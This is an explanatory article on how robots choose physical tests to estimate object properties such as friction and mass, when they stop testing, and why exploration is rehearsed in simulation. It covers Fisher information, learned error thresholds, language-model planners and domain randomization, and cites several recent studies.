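Doubling the puck's speed gives 16 times the information and 4 times the kinetic energy. The most informative test can also be the most hazardous, since a faster puck slides further and hits harder. The formula has no term for damage, so a robot that only maximises Fisher information will push as fast as its motors allow unless an engineer limits its speed or force. The robot could instead repeat a gentler test, though this takes longer. Information from independent measurements adds up, so sixteen slides at 1 m/s give as much information as one at 2 m/s, and each has a quarter of the energy.

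The fourth-power relationship also depends on the noise being the same at every speed. Misjudging the release speed by 5 per cent causes a 10 per cent error in friction, here 0.010, whatever the puck's speed. At 2 m/s this is already twice the error from measuring the distance, so a faster slide would add risk but very little accuracy.

The formula also contains the friction coefficient μ, which the robot does not know yet, so the robot has to plan its test around a guess or a range of plausible values. If μ is half the assumed value, the same slide gives 16 times as much information as predicted.

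Sathyanarayan and Abraham (2025), in *Behavior Synthesis via Contact-Aware Fisher Information Maximization*, included contact forces in the calculation and used a program to search for the robot movements that would yield the most information. The movements it found for learning mass, friction, stiffness and shape resembled the ways people use their hands. To learn the friction of a table, for example, the robot slid along the surface. Sinapov's robot used a fixed list of lifts, shakes and pushes, whereas this program calculated the movements.

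### Two unknowns at once

When several properties are unknown, Fisher information becomes a matrix, with an entry for each property and each pair of properties. Take the steady push, where the force is F = μmg and both the friction coefficient μ and the mass m are unknown. If the force sensor's noise is σ, the entries are

I_μμ = (mg)²/σ²

I_mm = (μg)²/σ²

I_μm = μmg²/σ²

Both I_μμ and I_mm can be large, which makes the push look informative. But they assume that the other property is already known. The information about friction that remains when the mass is unknown too is

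I_μμ − (I_μm)²/I_mm = (mg)²/σ² − (mg)²/σ² = 0

Statisticians call this remainder the *Schur complement*. It is zero no matter how accurate the sensor is, because any change in friction can be offset by a change in mass. If the robot also lets the puck slide freely, the stopping distance adds information about friction alone, and the remainder becomes v⁴/(4μ⁴g²σ_d²), where σ_d is the noise in the distance measurement.

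More energetic motion does not necessarily solve this problem. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, describe a mass that moves against damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Pushing the mass harder increases the total information, but a larger mass with less damping would still move in nearly the same way. Alternating between phases dominated by acceleration and phases dominated by speed works better.

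They tested this on a simple simulated system with either a sustained push or an alternating one. The fitted model reproduced the recorded motion almost perfectly in both cases, but only the alternating push gave the right parameter values and accurate predictions of a new motion. A robot that considers only total information may therefore take the extra risk of a faster test and still be unable to separate the two properties.

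### From exploration to a task

*ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) used Fisher information to plan tests for a real robot arm. It relies on exploration being easier than the task. A robot has to know a ball's mass to hit it to a chosen spot, but it can learn the mass by hitting the ball anywhere. A policy that explores well in an inaccurate simulator will therefore often explore well in reality too. The method has four steps.

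1. The robot trains an exploration policy in simulation. The policy learns to minimise tr(I⁻¹), the sum of the smallest possible error variances for all the unknown properties. The program estimates the sensitivity of each movement by changing a property slightly and comparing the simulated results. Because the true values are unknown, it averages over many possible ones.
2. The real robot runs this policy once, for a single episode.
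3. A program fits the simulator's property values to the recorded motion.
4. The robot trains a task policy in the corrected simulator, then performs the task in reality without further practice.

The exploration policies suited the objects well. The arm pushed both ends of a rod, turning it in each direction, to find out where its weight lay. In a simulated scene with a laptop, the robot interacted with the laptop 80 per cent of the time under the exploration policy, compared with 20 per cent under simpler methods.

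Memmel and colleagues also compared Fisher information with ensemble disagreement, the curiosity reward based on differences between learned models. The simulated scene contained a red ball with unknown friction and three blue balls as distractors. The robot rewarded for disagreement spent time on the blue balls, since their movements also led to new situations. The robot using Fisher information went for the red ball. This focus helps in measuring a property chosen in advance, but the robot would miss anything interesting about the blue balls.

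The tasks on the real arm were to balance a rod with an unknown weight distribution on a ledge, and to shoot a puck into a target zone on a slippery board. Each shot slightly changed the board's friction because the puck displaced the wax on it. The comparison policy used domain randomization and made no measurements.

| Task | ASID | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Rod, weight on the left | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
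| Rod, weight in the middle | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rod, weight on the right | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Puck, near zone | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Puck, far zone | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

ASID balanced the rod in 6 of 9 attempts, compared with 0 of 9 for the baseline, and hit the right zone in 7 of 10, compared with 3 of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first less than 1% of the time, and one as large as the second about 18% of the time. The rod was hardest to balance when its centre of mass was near the middle, because different estimates of the centre of mass could then fit the recorded motion.

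These real tests show that measuring first helps, but they do not show that Fisher information picks better measurements than chance, because the comparison robot took no measurements. The simulations did compare ASID with random exploration. After random exploration, the simulated rod tilted by an average of 12, 4 and 15 degrees for the three weight positions, compared with less than 1 degree after ASID's exploration. In a task of striking a ball to a target, the robot succeeded 11 per cent of the time after random exploration and 28 per cent after ASID's.

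ASID also has to fit the simulator and prepare a new task movement for every object. Aoyama and colleagues criticise this and instead use a trained policy that adjusts how it strikes a puck to the estimated properties.

### Which information is worth having

When many properties are unknown, a robot may waste time on ones that its data can't reveal. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the Fisher matrix to find the properties that a robot can estimate from its movements, and focus exploration on them. An unknown friction can still distort the estimate of a mass, so they keep the other properties in the calculation and use the Schur complement to count only the information that those properties cannot account for.

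In one test, a robot arm had to find the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, then pick up the one with the most friction and balance the stack. An error of 2 cm in the centre of mass was enough to topple it. The robot using the most successful method worked out mass and inertia first, then friction, and succeeded in 89 per cent of trials. Maximising the total information about all the properties succeeded in 8 per cent, and ignoring the properties that were harder to identify succeeded in 17 per cent.

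Shin and colleagues apply the same remainder to every property. They divide the movement into segments and score each property by the segment that separates it best from the others. A property that no segment separates greatly lowers the total score, so the program can't compensate by learning more about an easy one. In their tests, robots identified properties of their own bodies, not of objects. The table shows the average error as a percentage of each parameter's search range.

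| Method | Four-legged robot (50 parameters) | Humanoid (68 parameters) | Small drone (17 parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 7.3% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Lowest total variance, as in ASID | 10.3% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Best worst case | 13.5% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 36.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary movements | 11.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% |

Yu and colleagues' method worked well with the cubes but did much worse than ordinary movements on the four-legged robot. The test counted errors in all 50 parameters, while their method deliberately concentrates on a few. The best movements can thus depend on what the robot needs to learn. The "best worst case" method, which chooses movements to improve the data where they are least informative, was the most accurate on the drone but fell behind on the two larger robots.

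Choosing movements gave a smaller advantage on a real humanoid. Shin and colleagues did not know the robot's true parameter values, so they measured how well the fitted simulator predicted new motions. Their method reduced the prediction error by 14.4 per cent relative to the default simulator. Ordinary movements reduced it by 11.9 per cent, and the movements with the lowest total variance by 10.0 per cent. That last approach comes from *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025), where it improved real robots' performance on several tasks. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the robot and the parameters being estimated.

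### Finding a box by touch

Fisher information alone does not account for what the robot has already learned. A second slide of the puck at the same speed has as much Fisher information as the first, but it adds less to the robot's knowledge. Gordon, Baraki and colleagues (2025), in *Active Tactile Exploration for Rigid Body Pose and Shape Estimation*, combine the two quantities by dividing the new information by the old. For a single property, the expected information gain in bits is approximately

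EIG ≈ ½ log₂(1 + I_new/I_old)

After one slide at 1 m/s, a second at the same speed adds 0.5 bits of information. A second slide at 2 m/s instead would provide 16 times the Fisher information but add only four times as many bits (2.0).

In work presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, Gordon and colleagues used this formula to find an object's shape and position by touch alone. Their robot has two opposing fingers with soft sensors that detect contact and the direction of the surface. Touching an object can also move it, so the robot has to keep revising its estimates of both position and shape. Their program looks for a shape and a path that fit the sensor readings and come close to obeying the laws of contact, such as that solid objects should not overlap and friction should oppose sliding.

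For each action, both fingers move in a straight line towards the estimated centre of the object for one second. The program samples many pairs of approach directions, simulates them and keeps those with the highest expected gain, then samples new directions around them. If the fingers have already touched the left side and the top of a box, the program usually chooses an approach from the right.

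In simulation, the robot had to find boxes with sides between 3 and 6 cm. After five actions, chosen touches consistently brought the gap between the estimated and true surfaces below 4 mm, while random touches brought it to about 5 mm. For more complex solids such as octahedra, both methods reduced the gap to 5 mm within eight actions. Random touching needed three more actions than chosen touching to get reliably below 1 cm, but this difference was not statistically significant.

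The robot therefore needed less than 10 seconds of contact data for these simple shapes even when it touched them at random. Choosing the touches made the results more accurate and more consistent. The researchers used the object's true position to set up the first contact and counted the time from there, so it excludes the search for the object. It also excludes the computing time between touches.

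They repeated the test on a real box weighing about half a kilogram, with six trials per method. Chosen touches again gave a significantly better result after five actions. The estimates were less accurate than in simulation, largely because the robot's measurements of its finger positions were off by 3 to 5 mm. The sensors also did not reliably detect light touches, so the robot could explore only fairly heavy objects.

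The method assumes that the object has no hollows and slides without tipping over when touched. The robot can choose badly if its current estimate is wrong. In one simulated trial with random touches, the estimated centre lay outside the real object, and the fingers missed the object twice. This could still happen if the robot chose touches by information gain, because it predicts the value of each touch from the same estimate.

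## How does a robot know which properties matter and when to stop testing?

A robot can use expected information gain to rank the tests it could run next, but this measure gives it no good reason to stop, and every test takes time. In the soda-can experiment of Lin and colleagues, the robot saved over a minute for each weighing it skipped. Touching an object can also damage it, move it out of view, change it irreversibly or interfere with the later task, according to the survey *Active Visual Perception* (2025).

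Much of what a robot could learn also makes no difference to its job. To throw away the empty milk carton and keep the full one, it only has to distinguish 30 grams from a kilogram. A rough measurement of mass is enough, and the robot can ignore how much they bounce.

### The price of another test

More information does not always lead to a better decision. In the painted cup example, suppose the first tap has put the probability of metal at 90 per cent. A second tap would give some information on average, but it cannot improve the answer by itself. If it agrees with the first, the answer is still metal, and if it disagrees, the odds are even and the robot has no reason to change its answer. Only a third tap can break the tie, which raises the overall accuracy from 90 to 97 per cent.

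Whether the extra taps are worth making depends on the cost of delay. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and each further tap multiplies the result by the discount factor γ. Answering after the first tap is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 points. Tapping again, and a third time only if the first two taps conflict, is worth

0.80γ + 0.144γ²

With γ = 0.95, this comes to 0.89 points, so the robot should tap again. With γ = 0.8, it comes to 0.73, so it should answer at once.

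In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) trained simulated agents to handle this trade-off by trial and error, without any built-in knowledge of physics. In one task, the agent faced four blocks of the same size whose masses changed at random between trials. At each step it could either poke a block or name the heaviest one, which ended the trial. It received a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong answer or for failing to answer within 100 steps.

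The agents adjusted their testing to the difficulty of the question. When one block was usually much heavier than the rest, agents trained with γ = 0.95 answered as soon as they found a heavy one, which takes about two pokes on average. When the masses were often close, they usually poked at least four times, enough to try every block. Other agents, trained with γ = 0.99, which reduces the penalty for waiting, tested for longer. Each of these agents also tended to poke more in trials where the two heaviest blocks had nearly equal masses, though the number of pokes varied widely.

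The choice of pokes mattered too. When Denil and colleagues replaced the agent's pokes with random ones but still let it decide when to answer and which answer to give, it became less accurate at every level of difficulty.

In a second task, the agent had to knock over a tower of five blocks, some of them stuck together, and count the separate pieces. To check whether it had just learned to wait a fixed number of steps before answering, the researchers shortened the time between its actions, to as little as a tenth of the original. The agent then took many more steps but about the same number of seconds, so it was waiting for the tower to come apart.

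These agents had an easier task than a real robot because they pushed the blocks directly or with a large ball and had no arm to control. The question also specified which property mattered. Training fixes the penalty for delay, so changing that penalty requires training a new agent.

### Letting the task set the precision

Aoyama and colleagues wanted a robot to work out for itself which properties matter. The robot has one strike to send a puck into a 20-centimetre square. Six properties of the puck are unknown: its mass, its restitution, the friction that resists its first movement (static), the friction while it slides (dynamic), and the position of its centre of mass in two directions. The method has five steps.

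1. The researchers train a task policy in simulation and tell it the puck's true properties. This policy hits the target 98.7 per cent of the time.
2. They give the policy a wrong value for one property at a time and measure how its success falls as the error grows. Errors in dynamic friction and in the sideways position of the centre of mass do much more harm than errors in static friction.
3. For each property, they find the largest error that keeps success above a chosen fraction of its maximum. This is the property's error threshold.
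4. They train a second policy to explore. It earns a reward only when the estimates of all six properties are within their thresholds, and a penalty if it leaves the workspace. The networks that estimate the properties learn at the same time, from the pushes that this policy is making.
5. Outside the simulator the robot cannot calculate its error, so it has to rely on its uncertainty. The researchers run both policies in simulation, look at the successful trials, and set a limit for each property that a chosen share of those trials stay below. The robot strikes once every uncertainty is below its limit.

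In simulation, the robot explored for less than 1.2 seconds on average and then hit the target 90.1 per cent of the time. None of the seven alternatives exceeded 40 per cent. Some used a single policy for exploring and striking, which was rewarded only after the strike, so it was hard to learn which earlier nudges had helped. Others copied or reused a task policy that knew the true properties. Such a policy never needs to explore, so copying or reusing it does not teach the robot to explore. The comparison did not include methods like ASID, which go back to a simulator for each new object.

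Aoyama and colleagues also tried giving all six properties the same threshold.

| Error thresholds | Exploration succeeds | Strike succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Set separately from the task | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| All as loose as the loosest | 91.7% | 47.3% |
| All as tight as the tightest | 8.0% | 2.9% |

With loose thresholds, the robot stopped before it knew the important properties well enough. With tight ones, it had to measure even the unimportant properties precisely, so it almost never earned a reward and learned little.

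A real arm then struck three pucks, one sliding on ball bearings, one on nylon and one on aluminium. It estimated their dynamic friction at 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15 respectively, and succeeded in 8 of 9 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 57 and 98 per cent.

When the researchers moved a puck's centre of mass to one side, the exploration failed. The real puck moved differently from the simulated one, the estimates were wrong, and the uncertainty stayed above its limit, which at least indicated that the robot was not ready to strike. In another task, the robot had to push a box of eggs to the edge of a table without letting it fall. It succeeded in 5 of 5 trials with the eggs on the left side of the box and 3 of 5 with them on the right.

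### When errors combine

The method tests one property at a time, so it assumes that each error affects the task independently of the others. This can make a robot stop testing too early. Suppose it has to match the friction force on a box, μmg, to within 20 per cent. The method tests the friction coefficient and the mass separately, so it allows each estimate to be 20 per cent too high. If both are, the force is 44 per cent too high and the robot fails.

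The assumption can also make a robot keep testing for too long. If its friction estimate is 30 per cent too high and its mass estimate 23 per cent too low, the errors cancel and the force is right, but the robot keeps testing because both estimates are outside their thresholds. This task requires only the product of friction and mass, which the robot can measure with a single steady push, but under the rule it would have to continue testing after that.

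Testing combinations of errors would avoid both problems but require far more trials. With five error sizes for each of six properties, testing each property separately takes 30 sets of trials, while testing every combination takes 15,625. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that properties with linked effects would need a more complex reward.

In the striking task, the assumption seems to have done little harm. The exploration met its thresholds 92.3 per cent of the time, and the task policy succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time when given the true values. The product of these rates is 91 per cent, close to the robot's 90.1 per cent success rate.

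### Asking a language model what matters

A robot can also work out which properties are relevant from a description of the task. In *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), a robot has to clear all movable objects onto a mat. Its planner inserts a test push before any step that requires an object to be movable. It keeps separate records of whether an object has been tested and what the result was, so the robot does not keep pushing something that will not move. However, it treats every test as conclusive and keeps no measure of confidence.

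PhysCaP, the system of Lin and colleagues, uses a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two roles to make these decisions. As *Planner*, the model uses the scene and the results so far to judge whether each remaining measurement could change its answer. If none could, the robot stops testing and carries out the task. As *Prioritizer*, the model ranks the remaining tests by how many objects they could rule out and breaks ties by the time they take. Its instructions list a weighing as taking about 15 seconds and a squeeze about 40.

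Lin and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm on three tasks, running ten trials of each. The robot had to find the one empty can among four, the one ripe avocado among four, and the best of four cubes to put at the bottom of a grocery bag. The cubes looked alike, but two were heavier, and one of those two was stiffer. The table shows the average number of tests and the total robot time for successful trials.

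| Method | Empty can | Ripe avocado | Grocery bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Planner or Prioritizer | 4.0 tests, 397 s | 4.0 tests, 516 s | 9.2 tests, 1,019 s |
| Planner only | 3.8 tests, 368 s | 4.1 tests, 563 s | 7.8 tests, 853 s |
| Both roles in one request | 2.0 tests, 222 s | 2.7 tests, 384 s | 6.5 tests, 682 s |
| Planner and Prioritizer | 2.0 tests, 257 s | 2.0 tests, 300 s | 5.5 tests, 573 s |

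The full system took 35 to 44 per cent less time than the version without either role. Most of the saving came from testing the right objects first. With the Planner alone, the robot picked objects at random and saved almost no time on the cans and avocados. Even in random order, a robot that stops as soon as it finds the empty can should need at most 2.5 weighings on average, so the Planner often stopped late. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the unnecessary tests to confusion about which object the robot had already measured.

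The Prioritizer depends on visible clues, such as a straw in a can or the dark skin of an avocado. In a simulated version with four cups that looked equally full, the complete system found the empty one in 78 per cent of 50 trials. Without the Planner or Prioritizer, the system succeeded in 74 per cent and took about the same time, but it averaged 2.2 tests instead of 1.4.

The real robot also made mistakes. When several objects looked alike, a vague description such as "the dark avocado" could lead it to measure the wrong one, and a poor grip could spoil a measurement or end the trial. The Prioritizer sometimes ignored useful clues and tested nearly everything. In longer tasks, the system was worse at tracking which measurement belonged to which object.

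The Planner's question can end testing too early. For the painted cup, it would stop the tests after the first tap because no single further tap can change the answer, even though two together can. It works better for the cans, where one weighing is usually enough.

### Stopping too early and too late

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general models judge when they have enough information. In each of ten simulated kitchen tasks, the robot has to discover something hidden, then press a button to signal that it has finished. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the six models, completing 24 per cent of the tasks, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 23 per cent.

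The researchers analysed the failures of GPT-6 Astra and two other models. Missing evidence caused 38 to 41 per cent of them, such as when the model had never opened the right drawer or turned over the right cube. Failed movements caused only 19 to 23 per cent. In one task, the models had to find odd parcels by comparing groups of parcels on a balance. They put 71 to 84 per cent of the parcels they wrongly selected in the box before the weighings could show whether those parcels were odd.

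A model can also test for too long. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-6 Astra, given images from simulated touch sensors, had to find an empty can and move it within 400 actions. The model compared the cans, changed its grip and compared them again. It settled on the right can only at action 370 and ran out of actions before it could move the can. Across ten scenes, it succeeded in 5 with touch and 7 with vision alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

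### Learning from written experience

A robot that remembers its earlier attempts may not need to repeat the same tests. *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LEXP, a system that lets GPT-6 Astra control a two-armed robot. The model's weights stay fixed, and it improves through changes to the text and images it receives before each action.

A planner divides the task into steps and suggests how to do the current one. An experience module compares the suggestion with the results of recent actions and writes advice for the next action. It also stores lessons in words, each with the conditions under which it applies, the evidence for it and its limits. The robot can use these lessons in later attempts, but if a lesson conflicts with what the cameras currently show, the robot follows the cameras.

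The robot attempted 12 real tasks three times each, including picking up a potato chip intact and moving bread with tongs. With no record of its earlier actions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 2 of 36 trials. With a plain record of observations, actions and results, it succeeded in 19, and with LEXP, 23. Most of the improvement came from remembering the current attempt, and LEXP's additional gain could easily be due to chance. On three of the longer tasks, LEXP succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, compared with 3 of 9 when it could not store lessons.

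The bread task shows how a stored lesson can shorten an investigation. In the first attempt, the robot took 333 seconds to move for a better view of the tips of the tongs. The experience module recorded when such a check was useful. In the next two attempts, the robot moved the camera on its free arm to look at the tips after 88 and 83 seconds. These results come from a single sequence of three attempts. The robot had learned when to look, not how heavy or soft the bread was.

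LEXP's stopping rule is also written in words. The model may declare success only when it can see that the task is complete. It may give up only if it has evidence that the task is impossible, or if several substantially different attempts have failed in the same way and no safe alternative is left. The rule discourages giving up too soon, for example after one missed grasp, but it doesn't define how certain the model has to be.

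A stored lesson can also be wrong for the next object. In *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), a robot tests a proposed lesson through further interaction and relies on it only if the results support it. In a brick-insertion task, the robot succeeded 76 per cent of the time with this approach, compared with 23 per cent when it reused its past experiences directly.

### Is there a calibrated reason to stop?

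A robot can decide much faster with learned thresholds than with a language model. Aoyama's policy chooses a movement 24 times a second in simulation and usually finishes exploring in just over a second. In Yang's experiments with touch, GPT-6 Astra typically took 14 seconds to respond, though one response could contain several actions. That delay may be acceptable for weighing cans on a table, but a moving puck would stop long before the model replied.

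A language model is easier to adapt to a new task. Lin and colleagues wrote a page of instructions for each task, and the same system also worked on the soda cans with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 in place of Gemini. However, the system can measure only mass and stiffness. Aoyama and colleagues have to train new policies and measure new thresholds for each task, and they need a simulator that represents the task well. Their method also assumes the object's shape is fixed.

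Neither approach gives the robot a calibrated reason to stop. A robot is *calibrated* if it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time when it puts its chance of success at 90 per cent. Aoyama's uncertainty limits come only from successful trials, so they do not give a chance of success. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 trials, and 72 of those successes fall below the limit. If 18 of the 20 failures also fall below it, the success rate below the limit is 72 out of 90, or 80 per cent, which is no better than without a limit. If only 2 failures do, the rate is 97 per cent. The limits are still informative, because failed trials in a second simulator tended to have higher uncertainty about the properties that mattered most.

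Lin's Planner outputs only whether the information is sufficient, with a reason in words. It also treats measurements as exact. The robot counts any can below 100 grams as empty, but its weighings are off by 38 grams on average, so a can that reads 90 grams could easily weigh 120. This caused no trouble with the test cans, whose weights differed by much more than the error.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), which studies software agents rather than robots, suggests a way to improve a language model's judgement. Even in simple settings, the agents did not optimally balance the benefits of exploring against its drawbacks. They did better when the system first estimated the uncertainty and gave the model that estimate explicitly, so the model only had to choose the action. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes research on how a robot can judge whether it knows enough, with asking the user as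 an alternative to another test.

Checking calibration on real hardware would take many more trials than these studies ran. Confirming a 90 per cent success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 trials, while the real-robot experiments described here used at most 36 per method.

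## Why is exploration rehearsed in simulation first, and how is it done?

A robot may need millions of movements, most of them clumsy, to learn how to explore. Researchers therefore usually have a simulated robot make these movements and use a real one near the end.

### Ten million steps on one robot

Zarifis and colleagues trained a simulated arm for ten million steps. At 10 steps a second, a real robot would need about 278 hours, or more than eleven days without a pause. If one step in 10,000 ended in a damaging contact, the training would include 1,000 of them, about one every 17 minutes.

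A real robot also learns little during some of its practice time. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded how a small robot arm spent its time when one policy put a cube in a tray and another took it out again, so that in principle nobody had to reset the scene. In the first ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 56 per cent of the time the policies were running (242 of 434 seconds). In five later sessions, the robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting pose and checking the result. Under the simpler of two scheduling rules, a person still had to step in 5 times in 47 attempts, counting set-up at the start of a session. Both policies had already learned from human demonstrations, and a robot starting from nothing would probably fail more often.

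Practice also wears out the robot. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot designed to withstand learning on real hardware, with large motors and legs that cannot hit each other. During development, its feet wore down, a hip cover fractured and a leg housing cracked. A leg also broke in one learning trial and took ten minutes to repair. The researchers cut the random movements at the start of training from 5,000 steps to 2,000 for one of their two learning algorithms, partly because these movements could damage the robot.

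The same robot learned to walk in about an hour of real experience, in all five trials with each algorithm, which is good evidence that simulation is not always necessary. However, a walking robot mainly needs a floor, which is hard to break, while a robot that learns by handling household objects can break the objects as well as itself. Simulation did help the walking robot indirectly, because Lupu and colleagues chose the settings for one algorithm by testing 100 combinations on a simulated copy.

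### Why a curious beginner is a particular risk

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, whatever its reward. Training on a task gradually removes the movements that do not help, but a curious policy is rewarded for reaching situations that its models cannot yet predict, and some of these are harmful. If the robot knocks a glass jar off the table, the noise, the fragments and the sudden loss of weight are all new, so a reward for novelty or prediction error will be high, with no penalty for breaking the jar. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives a similar example from video games, where a curious agent learns to avoid dying only because restarting the level offers nothing new.

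Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, note that exploring according to a consistent plan could do more harm than moving at random. A robot that moves at random will rarely carry a jar to the edge of a table, but one that plans several steps ahead can. They list simulated exploration as a possible safety measure because it reduces the number of risky actions a robot tries in the real world. Some real exploration will probably always be necessary, they say, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation. They suggest learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more cautiously in reality.

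When a simulated jar breaks, the program restores it and starts the next trial, so nothing trains a policy to be gentle unless engineers write a penalty for force into the reward. Without that penalty, the policy will press just as hard on a real jar.

### What a simulator offers

The most obvious advantage of simulation is speed. In a benchmark of *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulator for robot learning, eight graphics processors ran 16,384 copies of a robot that was learning to grasp and lift an object. Together the copies took over 900,000 steps a second, including the time spent on learning, so ten million steps would take about 11 seconds. Each copy took only about 55 steps a second, so most of the speed comes from running many copies at once. These robots had no cameras, and simulating camera images is much slower.

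Soft objects are even slower to simulate, because their shape changes as the robot pushes them. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, ran 2.03 million steps a second when simulating a pole balanced on a cart, but only 8,860 when simulating a robot pushing a soft body. At that rate, ten million steps take about 19 minutes, not counting the time spent on learning. That is still nearly 900 times faster than one real robot, but the slowdown matters to a researcher who wants to try hundreds of versions of a reward.

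Trying many versions is a large part of the work. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies in simulation, each on the equivalent of about 13 hours of experience. One real robot would have needed more than three years to gather that much experience.

A simulator can also reset trials without manual work. It can put a cup back in exactly the same place, or start a trial with the cup already slipping out of the gripper. The simulator stores the true mass and friction of every object, and researchers can use these values to train the robot and to check its estimates.

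### Building the scene and varying its physics

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes a general procedure for moving a policy from simulation to reality. Engineers build a simulation that contains everything relevant to the task, make it as realistic as they can, and choose a training method that tolerates the remaining differences. They then train the policy, test it on the real robot, correct the simulation and train again.

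Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023) followed much of this procedure with a curiosity-driven robot in *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*. The robot has four legs with wheels on the ends. It balances on two and uses the other two as arms to open doors or move a package from a table into a bin. The simulated door's hinge and handle have adjustable resistance, and the researchers measured the door in their laboratory to find realistic values.

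They did not rely on those values being exact. Under *domain randomization*, each copy of the simulation gets its own physical properties, drawn at random from a chosen range. The policy has to maximise its average reward over the whole range:

max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with θ drawn from p(θ)

Here θ stands for the physical properties and p(θ) for the range they come from. Schwarke and colleagues drew these and several other properties uniformly.

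| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.375 to 1.125 |
| Mass of the package | 0.875 to 1.875 kg |
| Change in the robot's own mass | −5 to +5 kg |
| Constant resistance of the door hinge | 5 to 15 N m |

If the real values lie within these ranges, the policy has already been trained on similar ones. But a policy that cannot measure them has to use one compromise action for all of them. Suppose a puck has to stop within 10 cm of a target 1 metre away, and its friction coefficient can be anything from 0.05 to 0.20. A policy that never measures the friction does best by always assuming 0.18, but succeeds with only 24 per cent of the pucks. In the simulated striking task of Aoyama and colleagues, domain randomization alone succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Randomization works well when one way of acting suits the whole range, as it may for pushing a door, but the robot also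 has to measure when different values require different actions.

### Training with the answers visible

*Privileged training* uses information that is available in the simulator but not on the real robot. The most direct method is to give the policy the true friction or centre of mass as an input during training, then replace that value with an estimate on the real robot. The puck-striking policy of Aoyama and colleagues and the block-pushing policy in Phys2Real both work this way.

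Another method trains two policies, a teacher and a student. In *ContactExplorer*, the teacher is given the object's exact position and learns in 2,048 parallel simulations. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from incomplete information and then controls the real hand.

The student can copy a decision only if its own senses give it the evidence behind that decision. Suppose a teacher knows the friction of two identical-looking pucks and strikes the slippery one at 1 m/s and the rough one at 2 m/s, so that each slides 1 metre. A student that can't tell the pucks apart and minimises its average squared error will strike both at 1.5 m/s. The slippery puck then slides about 2.3 metres and the rough one less than 0.6. To tell them apart, the student would have to nudge the puck first, but this teacher never does that because it already knows the friction.

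Schwarke and colleagues used privileged information only in the curiosity reward. They computed this reward with Random Network Distillation, which rewards unfamiliar situations, and gave it only the angles and speeds of the door's hinge and handle and the robot's distance from the handle. They capped the distance at 2 metres so that the robot could not earn rewards for novelty by driving away. The angle of a door handle is hard for a real robot to measure, but the robot needs this angle only for the curiosity reward, which is not used after training.

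The task reward was 1 for every moment the door stood open at the right angle and 0 otherwise. In a typical successful run, the robot learned to stand, then played with the handle, then pushed the door slightly open, and finally discovered the task reward. The table shows how many of ten training runs succeeded with each type of reward. A run counted as successful if its final policy completed the task more than 25 per cent of the time.

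| Reward added to the task reward | Push door | Pull door | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity about everything the robot senses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-written hints | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity about the door or package | 5 to 7 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |

The ranges in the last row come from three different weights for curiosity. Hand-written hints, such as a reward for getting closer to the handle, were more reliable than curiosity on the easiest task but useless on the other two. Curiosity worked on all three tasks but often failed, and changing only the random numbers at the start of training could determine whether a run succeeded. These failures hardly matter in simulation, because a run takes one hour on a single graphics card and the researchers can keep the best policy. The best policies succeeded in 92 to 99 per cent of simulated attempts.

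For the package task, Schwarke and colleagues also penalised fast movements of the package and hard contact with the table. Such penalties make the skill harder to discover, so for the first half of training they gave them, and the other rewards for good posture and smooth movement, only a tenth of their normal weight. The robot could be rough while discovering the task but had to become gentle afterwards. This order would be dangerous on real hardware, because the robot would move most roughly before it had learned the task.

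The real robot then opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and moved packages more than 5 times in a row. It lost its grip on a package once but picked it up again. Fifteen straight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18 per cent. Visual markers showed the robot where the handle and the package were. It did not attempt the pull door because it lacked the simulated robot's hooks.

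### From the simulator to the real robot

Before the first real trial, the engineers should decide what the policy has to achieve in simulation. For the puck, they might require a 95 per cent success rate with friction values it has not practised with, no force above 10 N and no movement outside the workspace. If they also want to be 95 per cent confident that damaging contacts happen less than once in 10,000 steps, they need about 30,000 steps without one. A fast simulator can run that many in under a second.

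Passing such a test in the simulator where the policy was trained is weak evidence, because the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors. A harder test is to run the policy in a second simulator with different physics software, like the one Aoyama and colleagues used.

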